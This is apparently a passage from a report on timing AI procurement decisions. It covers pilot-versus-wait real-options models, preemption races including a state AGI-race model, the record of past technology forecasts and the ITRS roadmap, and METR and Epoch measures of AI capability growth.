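A pilot beats waiting when it costs less than it adds to the value of next year's decision. In the baseline with μ at 1.8, it adds 0.22, so a pilot costing 0.12 is worth running. With μ at 2.4, the firm could pay up to 0.69. Part of the gain comes from cases in which the firm would not otherwise have deployed. If the frontier turns out to be 2, a firm that ran the pilot makes a profit of 0.4 from deploying, while a firm that waited does not deploy. If the frontier reaches 3, both deploy, but the firm that ran the pilot makes 1.6 and the firm that waited makes 0.4.

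These results assume that what the firm learns from the pilot still applies next year, when it will be using a different model. Suppose half of that learning was specific to the old model, so that only 0.2 of the 0.4 remains. The pilot's maximum value then falls from 0.22 to 0.06. At a price of 0.12, the pilot loses 0.045, and the firm would have done better to wait.

The typical pilot of this kind is a polished demonstration. A team picks examples that work, adjusts the prompt until the output looks good and shows the result to senior managers. The team mostly learns how to get good output from that model. Some of that carries over to other models. Casey and colleagues tried several ways of adapting Verint's old prompt to a new model, and none was clearly better than leaving it alone. Prompts at Tursio, a company that sells a tool for searching business databases, carried over less well.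 *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's prompts, written for GPT-4-32k, passed every test on that model but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The failures included references to database columns that did not exist. After Tursio rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1, they passed every test on that model.

Tursio could find those failures because it had kept its tests, which were still valid even though its prompts no longer were. It then built a set of 110 questions from its customers' work for checking future models. At Verint, three people graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far the company could trust its automatic scoring, and it can reuse those grades for later models. An evaluation set like this would count toward ℓ in Tewari's model, as would a settled right to use the data or a list of the cases that a person has to decide.

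A supplier's published scores are a poor substitute for an organization's own tests. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated each question 50 times. Upgrades that raised the overall score by up to 7.3 points made answers reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. An organization whose work resembles those questions would get worse results from an upgrade that the supplier reports as an improvement. Yet only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's study mentioned any kind of evaluation, and most projects simply replaced one model's name with another's.

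### Testing the assumptions

Tewari's first result is that uncertainty about the frontier raises the value of waiting and piloting but doesn't change the value of deploying. McDonald and Siegel also found that uncertainty raises the value of waiting. The value of deploying depends only on the average outcome, because a firm that has deployed gets the bad outcomes as well as the good ones.

This result depends on the model's assumption that the early deployer can never pay to replace its system, however good the new AI turns out to be. Suppose instead that it can replace the system next year for 1, half the original cost, because its data connections and trained staff carry over. Let its upgrade capture be 0.2. We can then compare two cases with the same average frontier.

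- If the frontier will certainly be 1.8, the firm keeps its old system, which yields 1.16. Replacing it would yield only 0.8 after the cost.
- If the frontier is equally likely to be 1 or 2.6, the firm keeps the old system in the bad case, for a surplus of 1. In the good case it replaces the system and gets 1.6 after the cost. The average is 1.3.

Uncertainty raises the value of deploying from −0.098 to 0.035, but it raises the value of the pilot more, from 0.032 to 0.412. Tewari's result therefore holds in a weaker form in this example, and how much weaker depends on the price of replacement. At the full price of 2, the firm would keep its old system even with the frontier at 2.6, so uncertainty would not change the value of deploying.

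In *When is it Better to Wait for a New Version?*, Chronopoulos and Siddiqui (2014) studied a firm that can replace one version after another. They found that if the firm buys every version, uncertainty about future versions can make it invest in the present one sooner. The limited evidence from real firms tends to support Tewari. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey by Hoppe (2002), cites a study of printed circuit board makers in which uncertainty about technological progress discouraged firms from adopting the process then available.

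The model understates the costs of a firm that never upgrades. When ρ is zero, the firm's system can still run on today's AI next year at no extra cost. A firm that rents its AI model often can't do that, because the supplier will withdraw the model. According to Casey and colleagues, this happens to Verint's products about every 12 months. Such a firm has to pay for some kind of migration to keep its system running.

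Tewari also treats modularity as free, as he acknowledges. With μ at 1.8, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 adds £0.456 million to the value of deploying, which then beats the pilot by £0.241 million. If the modular design added more than 12% to the £2 million cost, the pilot would be the better choice. Kim's data give a rough idea of the added cost. Projects that added an intermediate layer while changing models wrote a median of 164 new lines of code, compared with 8 for projects that changed models without a layer. For a simple application, adding the layer takes about as much new code as 20 ordinary model changes. Lines of code are a crude measure of cost, and the projects that added a layer may have been more complicated already. Still, a small tool may not need a modular design.

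The pilot's learning is also certain in the model. If the pilot instead yields either the full 0.4 or nothing, it needs a 54% chance of success to be worth more than waiting. That figure is probably too high, because a real pilot can also save the firm from a bad rollout. Hoppe describes a model by McCardle in which information costs money and the firm needs one threshold for when to stop studying and adopt, and another for when to stop and reject. A pilot plan that defines only success lacks the second threshold.

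Tewari says the baseline numbers are illustrations, and the results are sensitive to them. In the example, the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from a full deployment, although he notes that full deployment may teach more because it exposes staff to real conditions. If both raise ability by 0.2, the pilot is no longer worth running when μ is 1.8, and deploying becomes the best choice at an upgrade capture of 0.35. The results also depend on the short horizon, because a firm that deploys next year pays the whole £2 million for a single year of use. If every system ran for one more year, with the frontier staying at M, the upgrade capture needed for deploying to beat the pilot would rise from 0.48 to 0.90, because the firm would benefit from the pilot's extra learning for longer.

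A planner therefore shouldn't use 0.48 as a target. The formulas are more useful for finding which estimate the decision depends on. If the best choice changes when the pilot is assumed to be slightly less informative, the organization should examine the pilot's design before it argues about forecasts of AI progress.

### When rivals make waiting expensive

Tewari allows for competition by subtracting a cost of delay from the values of waiting and piloting. If delay costs 0.1, the pilot in the baseline is worth only 0.017, and the upgrade capture at which the firm should deploy falls from 0.48 to 0.35. He suggests that a late firm's losses could include customers, rights to data and access to the few people who can install the system. The cost is fixed in his model, but in a real race it depends on what rivals do.

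Economists call a race to move first a *preemption game*. Suppose two firms can adopt a technology whose cost is falling. Being first is worth 5 in year three, 4 in year two, 2 in year one and less than nothing today, while being second is always worth 2. Each firm would like to be first in year three. But if one plans to move then, the other gains by moving in year two. The first firm can respond by moving in year one, but the undercutting stops there because being first is then worth no more than being second. By moving early to avoid coming second, the leader gets 2 instead of the 5 it could have had by being first in year three.

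*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) proves that the threat of preemption makes the two firms' payoffs equal in this way. It also finds that both firms may adopt late if the gain from moving first is small enough. Rivals can even wait longer than a firm with no competitors. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002), two firms compete for a patent, and each may hold back for fear of starting a race.

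The prospect of better technology weakens the incentive to be first. *Strategic technology adoption taking into account future technological improvements* (Huisman and Kort, 2004) models two firms that can adopt the current technology or wait for a better one. If the better one is unlikely to arrive soon, the firms race to adopt the current technology. As its arrival becomes more likely, the firm that adopts second starts to do better, because it gets the newer technology, and each firm tries to outwait the other. When arrival is very likely, both firms skip the current technology. A buyer who expects a much better AI model within a year is closer to the waiting contest than to the race.

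The historical evidence is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that in towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset presses. This suggests fear of a rival had been speeding up adoption. She also cites research on 50 product markets in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average.

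### Who is in a race

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line of text. A frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. A company that delays releasing a finished model by three months could therefore lose much of the model's commercial life. A buyer loses much less from a delay, because the old model still works. The half-life of a model's revenue share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and in translation the share did not decline. Zhang and colleagues expect large organizations with tested systems to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

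Release dates alone don't prove that a developer is racing competitors. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a single developer that can make cheap, reversible changes ("patches") or costly changes that are harder to reverse ("pivots"). Even without competitors, the developer goes through quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional large releases. So a ministry that sees three major releases in a month shouldn't conclude that it must hurry too.

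Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzes a much more dangerous race, in which two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and D the loss to each state if it isn't. When the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

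Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state expects the same loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between the two. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Leading has a positive expected value only if V is above 37.5, but each state prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5. If V is 25, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region. If D were 1,000, it would run from 12.5 to 262.5.

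The comparison assumes that one of the states will deploy. If neither did, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 10. Holding back is therefore also stable in this example, if each state trusts the other to do the same. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar conclusion. He replies that it describes the situation before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and each side assumes that the other will speed up. His result depends on that assumption.

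An ordinary hospital is in a very different position. If its software for writing up patient notes makes dangerous mistakes, the harm falls on its own patients and budget, not on the hospital across town, so the risk doesn't cancel out and remains a reason for caution. If the other hospital deploys first, this one can still buy the same software a year later, perhaps in a better version, and can ask how the first installation went. Hoppe reports Riordan's finding that regulating prices and market entry weakens the incentive to preempt rivals, and many hospitals work under such rules.

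The more likely problem for hospitals is that each waits for another to go first. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which the first adopter reveals the technology's quality to everyone else. Every firm then prefers to be second, and possibly none ever adopts. A national health service could solve this by paying one hospital to run the pilot and requiring it to publish the results.

A hospital faces a race when something scarce goes to whoever acts first. It may compete with a private rival for patients or doctors who care about the software. A supplier may be able to install its system at only five sites this year, or a grant may have a closing date. In each case, the hospital can estimate what it would lose by acting later and enter that in the model as the cost of delay. In the baseline with an upgrade capture of 0.4, deploying is worth 0.054 and piloting 0.117, so a cost of delay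 above 0.063, or £63,000, would justify skipping the pilot.

Most ministries have no rival for their work. If another country's immigration department automates its interview summaries first, the Home Office loses no cases to it. Caseworkers still lose time while the Home Office waits, but they lose the same amount whether or not another country automates first. A defense ministry or a cybersecurity agency has an opponent who can use AI against it, and buying a better system later may not reverse a defeat suffered during the wait. Such an organization has good reason to set a high cost of delay, though signing a contract early helps against an opponent only if it brings a system into use sooner.

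## How accurate past technology forecasts and roadmaps have been

Tewari's model requires an estimate of how good the frontier will be next year, and a program that runs for several years needs a forecast further ahead. Researchers have checked several large sets of old technology forecasts against what happened. Their results range from 14% to 76% right, but they did not all define "right" the same way.

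### Whether a technology exists by the date

The 76% figure comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. At the time, Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They collected 81 predictions about war in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the papers of an Army planning project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. The predictions included laser-guided tank munitions and swarms of armed drones able to destroy numerous ground targets.

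Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), giving 637 scores. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also counted 81% of the predictions as at least half true, and 89% as identifying a line of research that had made progress and was still attracting funding. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) again put accuracy at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

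### Whether it arrives on time

Fye and colleagues (2013) used a stricter definition of success in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Each forecast in their sample named a year, and they counted it as a success only if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2000, it had to arrive between 1997 and 2003.

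Under this rule, a two-year forecast can be off by about seven months and still count as a success, a ten-year forecast by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allows them a larger error.

Fye's team worked for the Pentagon, which then paid for a larger study. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them (New Space Economy, *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*, 2026). Shorter-term forecasts were again more accurate than longer-term ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing. The analysts could not build a model that predicted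 which forecasts would be accurate, so a planner can't reliably identify accurate ones in advance by method, subject or source.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The sample covered economies, populations and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. This fits poorly with the sharp drop after ten years in Fye's data, although the mix of subjects may explain the difference. A planner should expect long forecasts to be poor but shouldn't assume that a nine-year forecast is much more reliable than an eleven-year one.

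At least one project, TechCast, reports better timing. It forecasts the year a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. According to Kott and Perconti, its average errors at a ten-year horizon are +3 and −1 years, mostly within Fye's limits. But experts apparently judged when each technology had reached 30%, which leaves more room for opinion than sales records would.

Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods. Expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. An agency could therefore ask experts which AI uses are likely to become practical, and estimate the dates from trends in price and performance.

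### How one forecast can be both right and wrong

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2000 that drones able to carry medicines between hospitals will arrive in 2020. A company builds such a drone in 2011 and proves it in tests. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast is entirely true because the drone exists by 2020. Fye's rule allows an error of 30 percent of the 20-year forecast period, or six years, so the drone had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Under that rule, the forecast fails because the drone arrived three years too early.

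The 76% and the 14% can therefore both be correct. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and studied forecasts of 20 years or more, which Fye's team had removed as outliers. As far as these studies show, nobody has scored one set of forecasts by both rules, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the rules rather than the forecasts.

Suppose that the aviation regulator in another country doesn't allow these flights until 2029. A hospital there that built landing pads for 2020 would have to wait nine years to use them. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, this delay wouldn't count against the forecast, because the rule counts a system that works in any developed country. Under Fye's, it would count only if the forecaster had predicted when service would start in that country. New Space Economy recommends that users of forecasts separate technical feasibility, prototype demonstration,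 operational deployment, commercial adoption and large-scale economic effect, because a forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the next.

A procurement planner needs to know when her organization will be able to buy the system and put it into use, so she should look for forecasts of that event and judge them on timing. How much error she can accept depends on her plan. If her supplier will hold a price for 12 months, a forecast that is off by three years is useless to her, even though it would pass Fye's rule at a ten-year horizon. Kott and Perconti's rule suits the manager of a research budget, who wants to know which technologies are worth funding and can wait for them.

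Timing matters even more when a program depends on several new technologies. If it needs three, and each independently has a 38% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is about 5%. At 76% each, it is about 44%. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, gives the example of Future Combat Systems, an ambitious Army program that failed. He argues that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology would not be ready for decades. The Army started too early even though the 81 predictions Kott and Perconti assessed, which date from the same decade, scored well on average.

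### Weaknesses in the 76%

Kott and Perconti dropped predictions that were too vague to score, such as a "growing role of information". This probably made the test harder, because vague predictions are seldom wrong. But the 76% applies only to specific predictions, and much of what planners read is not specific.

They also removed qualifiers. If a source thought a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some field of research, they changed this to say it would be available. That was hard on the forecasters, some of whom had discussed the uncertainties at length. It also left planners unable to tell whether the confident predictions came true more often than the hesitant ones.

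All ten assessors were civilian employees of the US Army. They knew the subject well, but people who have spent 20 or 30 years developing military technology may be inclined to see progress in it. They also had to interpret the predictions. In one published example, seven assessors considered whether "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor". The V-22 Osprey, a military tilt-rotor aircraft, had been in service since 2007, but six assessors gave the prediction half marks and one gave it zero, perhaps because the Osprey mainly carries troops and cargo. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than averaging the scores, and gave more weight to the assessors they understood to know the field best.

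The 89% figure is the weakest of the three. Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts themselves, and a forecast could count as a success even if the technology was still only promising 30 years later.

The paper came out in 2018, but most of the predictions were for 2020 and a few were for 2025. Scoring them early could only lower the scores of most predictions, because a missing system still had time to appear, but it could raise the scores of the few predictions that something would not happen. O'Hanlon, for example, expected no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two of the other sources expected aircraft with lasers that could shoot down other aircraft. These predictions can't all be right, and the group's average accuracy could not have helped a planner in 2000 decide which to believe.

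A more serious problem is that Kott and Perconti had no baseline. One of the 81 predictions was that armies would make wide use of computers on the battlefield, which few people in the 1990s would have doubted. Without knowing how an informed guesser would have scored, it is hard to say how impressive 76% is. Kott and Perconti compare it with a study in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) had proved right, compared with the nine that someone tossing a coin would have got right on average.

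Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast, which they describe as perhaps a far more profound limitation than the others. This omission matters a great deal for AI. The score would still have been 76% if a capability leap that none of the five sources imagined had made half of the Army's equipment obsolete in 2015.

### Why computing forecasts did better

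Accuracy also depends on the subject. In Kott and Perconti's study, predictions about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons aimed at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialized. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication met that standard, but no more than half did in any other field. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some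 technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, put the overall share at about 45%. The four best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to people's homes and business use of computers, while the four worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright's 45% should be compared with Kott and Perconti's 76% rather than Fye's 14%, because his experts judged whether an innovation had occurred, not how close it came to a predicted year. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, checked the list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. He had earlier estimated that his own and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate, so forecasters may be more generous when they grade their own work. In AI, however, the State of AI Report's *Predictions* counts only 33 clear hits among its 69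 graded yearly predictions.

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper every year, so a forecaster could extend those trends and ask what people would do with the improved machines, whereas human hibernation had no such trend to extend.

Kott found a similar trend in weapons. He measured how much energy a weapon could direct at a target in a given time, relative to its weight, for weapons from the longbow to the modern tank. The figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. The overall curve is fairly smooth because new types of weapon took over as older ones reached their limits. This smoothness helps someone forecasting the whole field more than it helps a buyer, who has to choose one type and may choose one whose performance is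 about to level off.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser concludes that they expected about that share to come true, though he admits the book is ambiguous. A planner who relied on the list would have been wrong about half of it. In the same book, they warned that uncertainty is usually very large beyond five or ten years. One partial answer they suggested was "deliberately to build greater flexibility into both systems and programs".

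### The semiconductor roadmap

The best-known of these trends was in computer chips, and the industry published a roadmap for it. The US Semiconductor Industry Association organized the first edition in 1992. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the roadmap became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). In it, engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and research laboratories set out what the industry would need over the next 15 years.

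The ITRS was partly a forecast and partly a way to coordinate. Making a smaller transistor requires new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. With a shared timetable, each supplier knew what to have ready and by when. The timetable also affected the outcome. According to the 2001 edition, chipmakers often treated its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. The 1994 roadmap projected that the width of features on a chip would shrink by 30% every three years, but the industry achieved this every two years. Over six years, that meant three rounds of shrinking instead of two, which fit about twice as many transistors in the same area as projected.

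The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) projected the half-pitch and clock speed of future chips. The *half-pitch* is half the distance between neighboring lines in a chip's wiring, so a smaller half-pitch allows more transistors in the same area. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, in billions (GHz). The 2007 edition gave new projections for both.

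| Year | Clock speed, 2001 edition (GHz) | Clock speed, 2007 edition (GHz) | Memory half-pitch, 2001 edition (nm) | Memory half-pitch, 2007 edition (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 65 | 65 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 45 | 45 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 | 32 | 32 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | 22 | 22 |

Over six years, the engineers cut their clock speed forecast for 2016 by two thirds but left their half-pitch forecast unchanged. Even the lower clock speed was far too high. Between 2007 and 2016, Intel's fastest desktop processors went from about 3 GHz to a little over 4 GHz, and IBM's fastest server and mainframe chips went from 4.7 GHz to about 5 GHz. The 2007 edition also projected 14.3 GHz for 2022, but the fastest desktop chips that year briefly reached just under 6 GHz.

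The 2001 edition projected transistor density much more accurately than clock speed. It projected that high-performance processors would have about 2,850 million transistors per square centimeter in 2016. A 22-core server chip that Intel released that year had about 1,600 million, and the main chip in Apple's iPhone 7 had about 2,600 million. So after 15 years, the density projection was too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8, and the clock speed projection was too high by a factor of six or seven.

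Heat caused most of the difference. A chip uses more power when it runs faster, and by the mid-2000s the fastest processors were close to the limit of what a computer could affordably cool. The engineers had previously assumed that clock speed would rise at the same rate as transistor speed. In the 2007 edition, they still expected transistors to get about 17% faster each year, but they cut the expected growth in clock speed from 17% a year to 8% because they assumed that a chip could use no more than about 200 watts.

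A planner who checked the roadmap against its first few years of results would have found it accurate on clock speed as well as density. The 2001 edition projected 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor by the end of that year. But Intel had just canceled its planned 4 GHz version, and its desktop chips did not pass 4 GHz for years.

The difference mattered to people who bought computers to run software faster. In 2001, a company with a slow program could have read the roadmap and expected clock speeds to quadruple by 2007. Chipmakers did keep adding transistors, but used many of them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A program benefits from extra cores only if programmers can divide its work among them. The Arizona astronomers who calculated when to delay a long computation would have had the same problem, because their rule assumes next year's machine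 will finish the same job sooner.

An AI buyer who plans around benchmark scores faces a similar risk, because the scores may keep rising on schedule after the benefit to her has stopped growing. She should forecast the measure that justifies the purchase, such as minutes saved per case.

The roadmap's good record on density is little reason to trust other technology roadmaps. It was accurate partly because hundreds of companies worked to meet it, and a timetable that only one company follows has no such support. Its editors printed in red the targets that no one yet knew how to manufacture, and warned that it would be a serious mistake to assume that every number was sure to be met. In the 2001 edition, most of these red areas began within five years.

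### Whether errors run early or late

Studies that scored past forecasts don't support adding a standard delay to every date to correct for errors. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time a technology would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. The chip industry's roadmaps erred in both directions within a few years. Density grew faster than the 1994 roadmap projected, and clock speed grew much more slowly than the 2001 edition projected.

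However, analysts can calculate how early or late a forecast was only if the event has happened, which leaves out events that are still to come or never happen. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had not occurred by 2000, so all of those came later than forecast, if at all. When such cases are included, technologies arrive later than forecast more often than earlier.

The forecaster's motives matter too. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists reasons why people in the US military expect too much of new technology: they underestimate how long their own projects will take, the armed services compete for money, and program managers who need funding may deliberately overstate their programs' prospects. A date from someone asking for a budget is therefore more likely to be too early than one from someone with nothing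 to gain, and the delays in weapon programs are consistent with this.

Late arrivals can also do more harm than early ones. If a better AI model arrives a year earlier than forecast, an agency with a working system loses only the extra benefit of using the new one sooner. If the model arrives two years late, an agency that has already closed its old service has no service for those two years. An agency that can't tell whether a model will arrive early or late should therefore keep its old system running until the new one works in its own offices.

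## How predictable AI capability is over the length of a deployment

AI has steady trends like those that helped Kahn and Wiener forecast computing. The most widely quoted comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

### METR's time horizon

METR pays specialists to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives each AI model several tries at the same tasks. Models usually complete the short tasks and mostly fail at the long ones, so METR can fit a curve of success rate against task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

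METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human specialists, and the model typically finishes them several times faster. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The specialists started each task without knowing the project, like a new contractor, so someone who already knew it might need much less time.

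METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

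The level of a model's time horizon is much less certain than the rate at which horizons are growing. Before the update, none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours, and METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66. "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements," Joel Becker of METR said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. METR (2026) traced most of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks in a technical note from March, which found that this choice often doubles or halves the estimate.

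ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Estimates of the doubling time from earlier data were a little longer than 3.6 months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark, gives 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. It also estimates a time horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure.

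### What the rate implies over a lead time

A planner could reasonably take 3.6 months as the latest estimate and 5.1 as a cautious one. The horizon would then grow by these factors:

| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 5.1 months | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 24 | 102 | 48 | 26 | 4 |
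| 48 | 10,300 | 2,300 | 680 | 15 |

A small error in the doubling time matters over 24 months. If the true doubling time is 10% shorter than 3.6 months, the horizon grows 170-fold, and if it is 10% longer, 67-fold. With a starting horizon of one 40-hour week, the 24-month row ranges from about six months of one person's work to two years. The 48-month row ranges from 14 years to about 200. Nobody can time a person on a task that long, so the measure stops being usable before a four-year program ends.

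The same error is much smaller when measured in time. At the slower rate, the horizon would still grow 102-fold, but it would take ten months longer. A planner who knows what level of capability she needs should therefore forecast when AI will reach it, rather than what level AI will have reached by launch day. If her work needs a horizon of four working weeks, that is two doublings away, which would take 7 months at the faster rate and 10 at the slower one. If METR's starting figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by another four to six months.

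All this assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data are compatible with several growth paths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the past growth may have required relatively little improvement in AI capability.

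The tasks also have clear answers that a computer can check. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, even where they grow at a similar rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, work with a horizon 100 times shorter is two years behind. Planners therefore can't use the chart to predict when AI will be able to do a task that depends on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

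### A composite index as a second check

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it doesn't rely on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI publishes a trend line for the index and a 90% range for the next record-setting model's score. On 3 December 2026, the trend line was at 168.8 and the range was 165.2 to 175.0. If the trend rises 14 points a year, that range extends from about three months behind the trend to five months ahead of it.

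The trend has passed one test. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models released up to June 2026, and by the end of September the line had reached 166.4. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which was out by then, scored 166. That test covered only three months, though, and the range allows only for scatter around the trend and error in fitting it, not for a change in the trend itself.

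A buyer also needs to know which supplier will have the best model for a given job, but a forecast of the index predicts only how good the best model will be on average. Lee finds, for example, that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics, with 170 points, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

### How dated forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the future of AI and other risks. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

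METR's early estimate of the rate was also too slow. In March 2025 it put the doubling time at about seven months, while noting that progress might have sped up in 2024. A planner who applied that rate to GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have expected about 10 hours by November 2026. METR's new figure is about 40 hours, though it comes from a revised set of tasks.

Forecasters can overcorrect after a miss. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls guessing that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. After METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, the forecaster raised the guess to over 100 hours. The outcome looks likely to fall between the two guesses.

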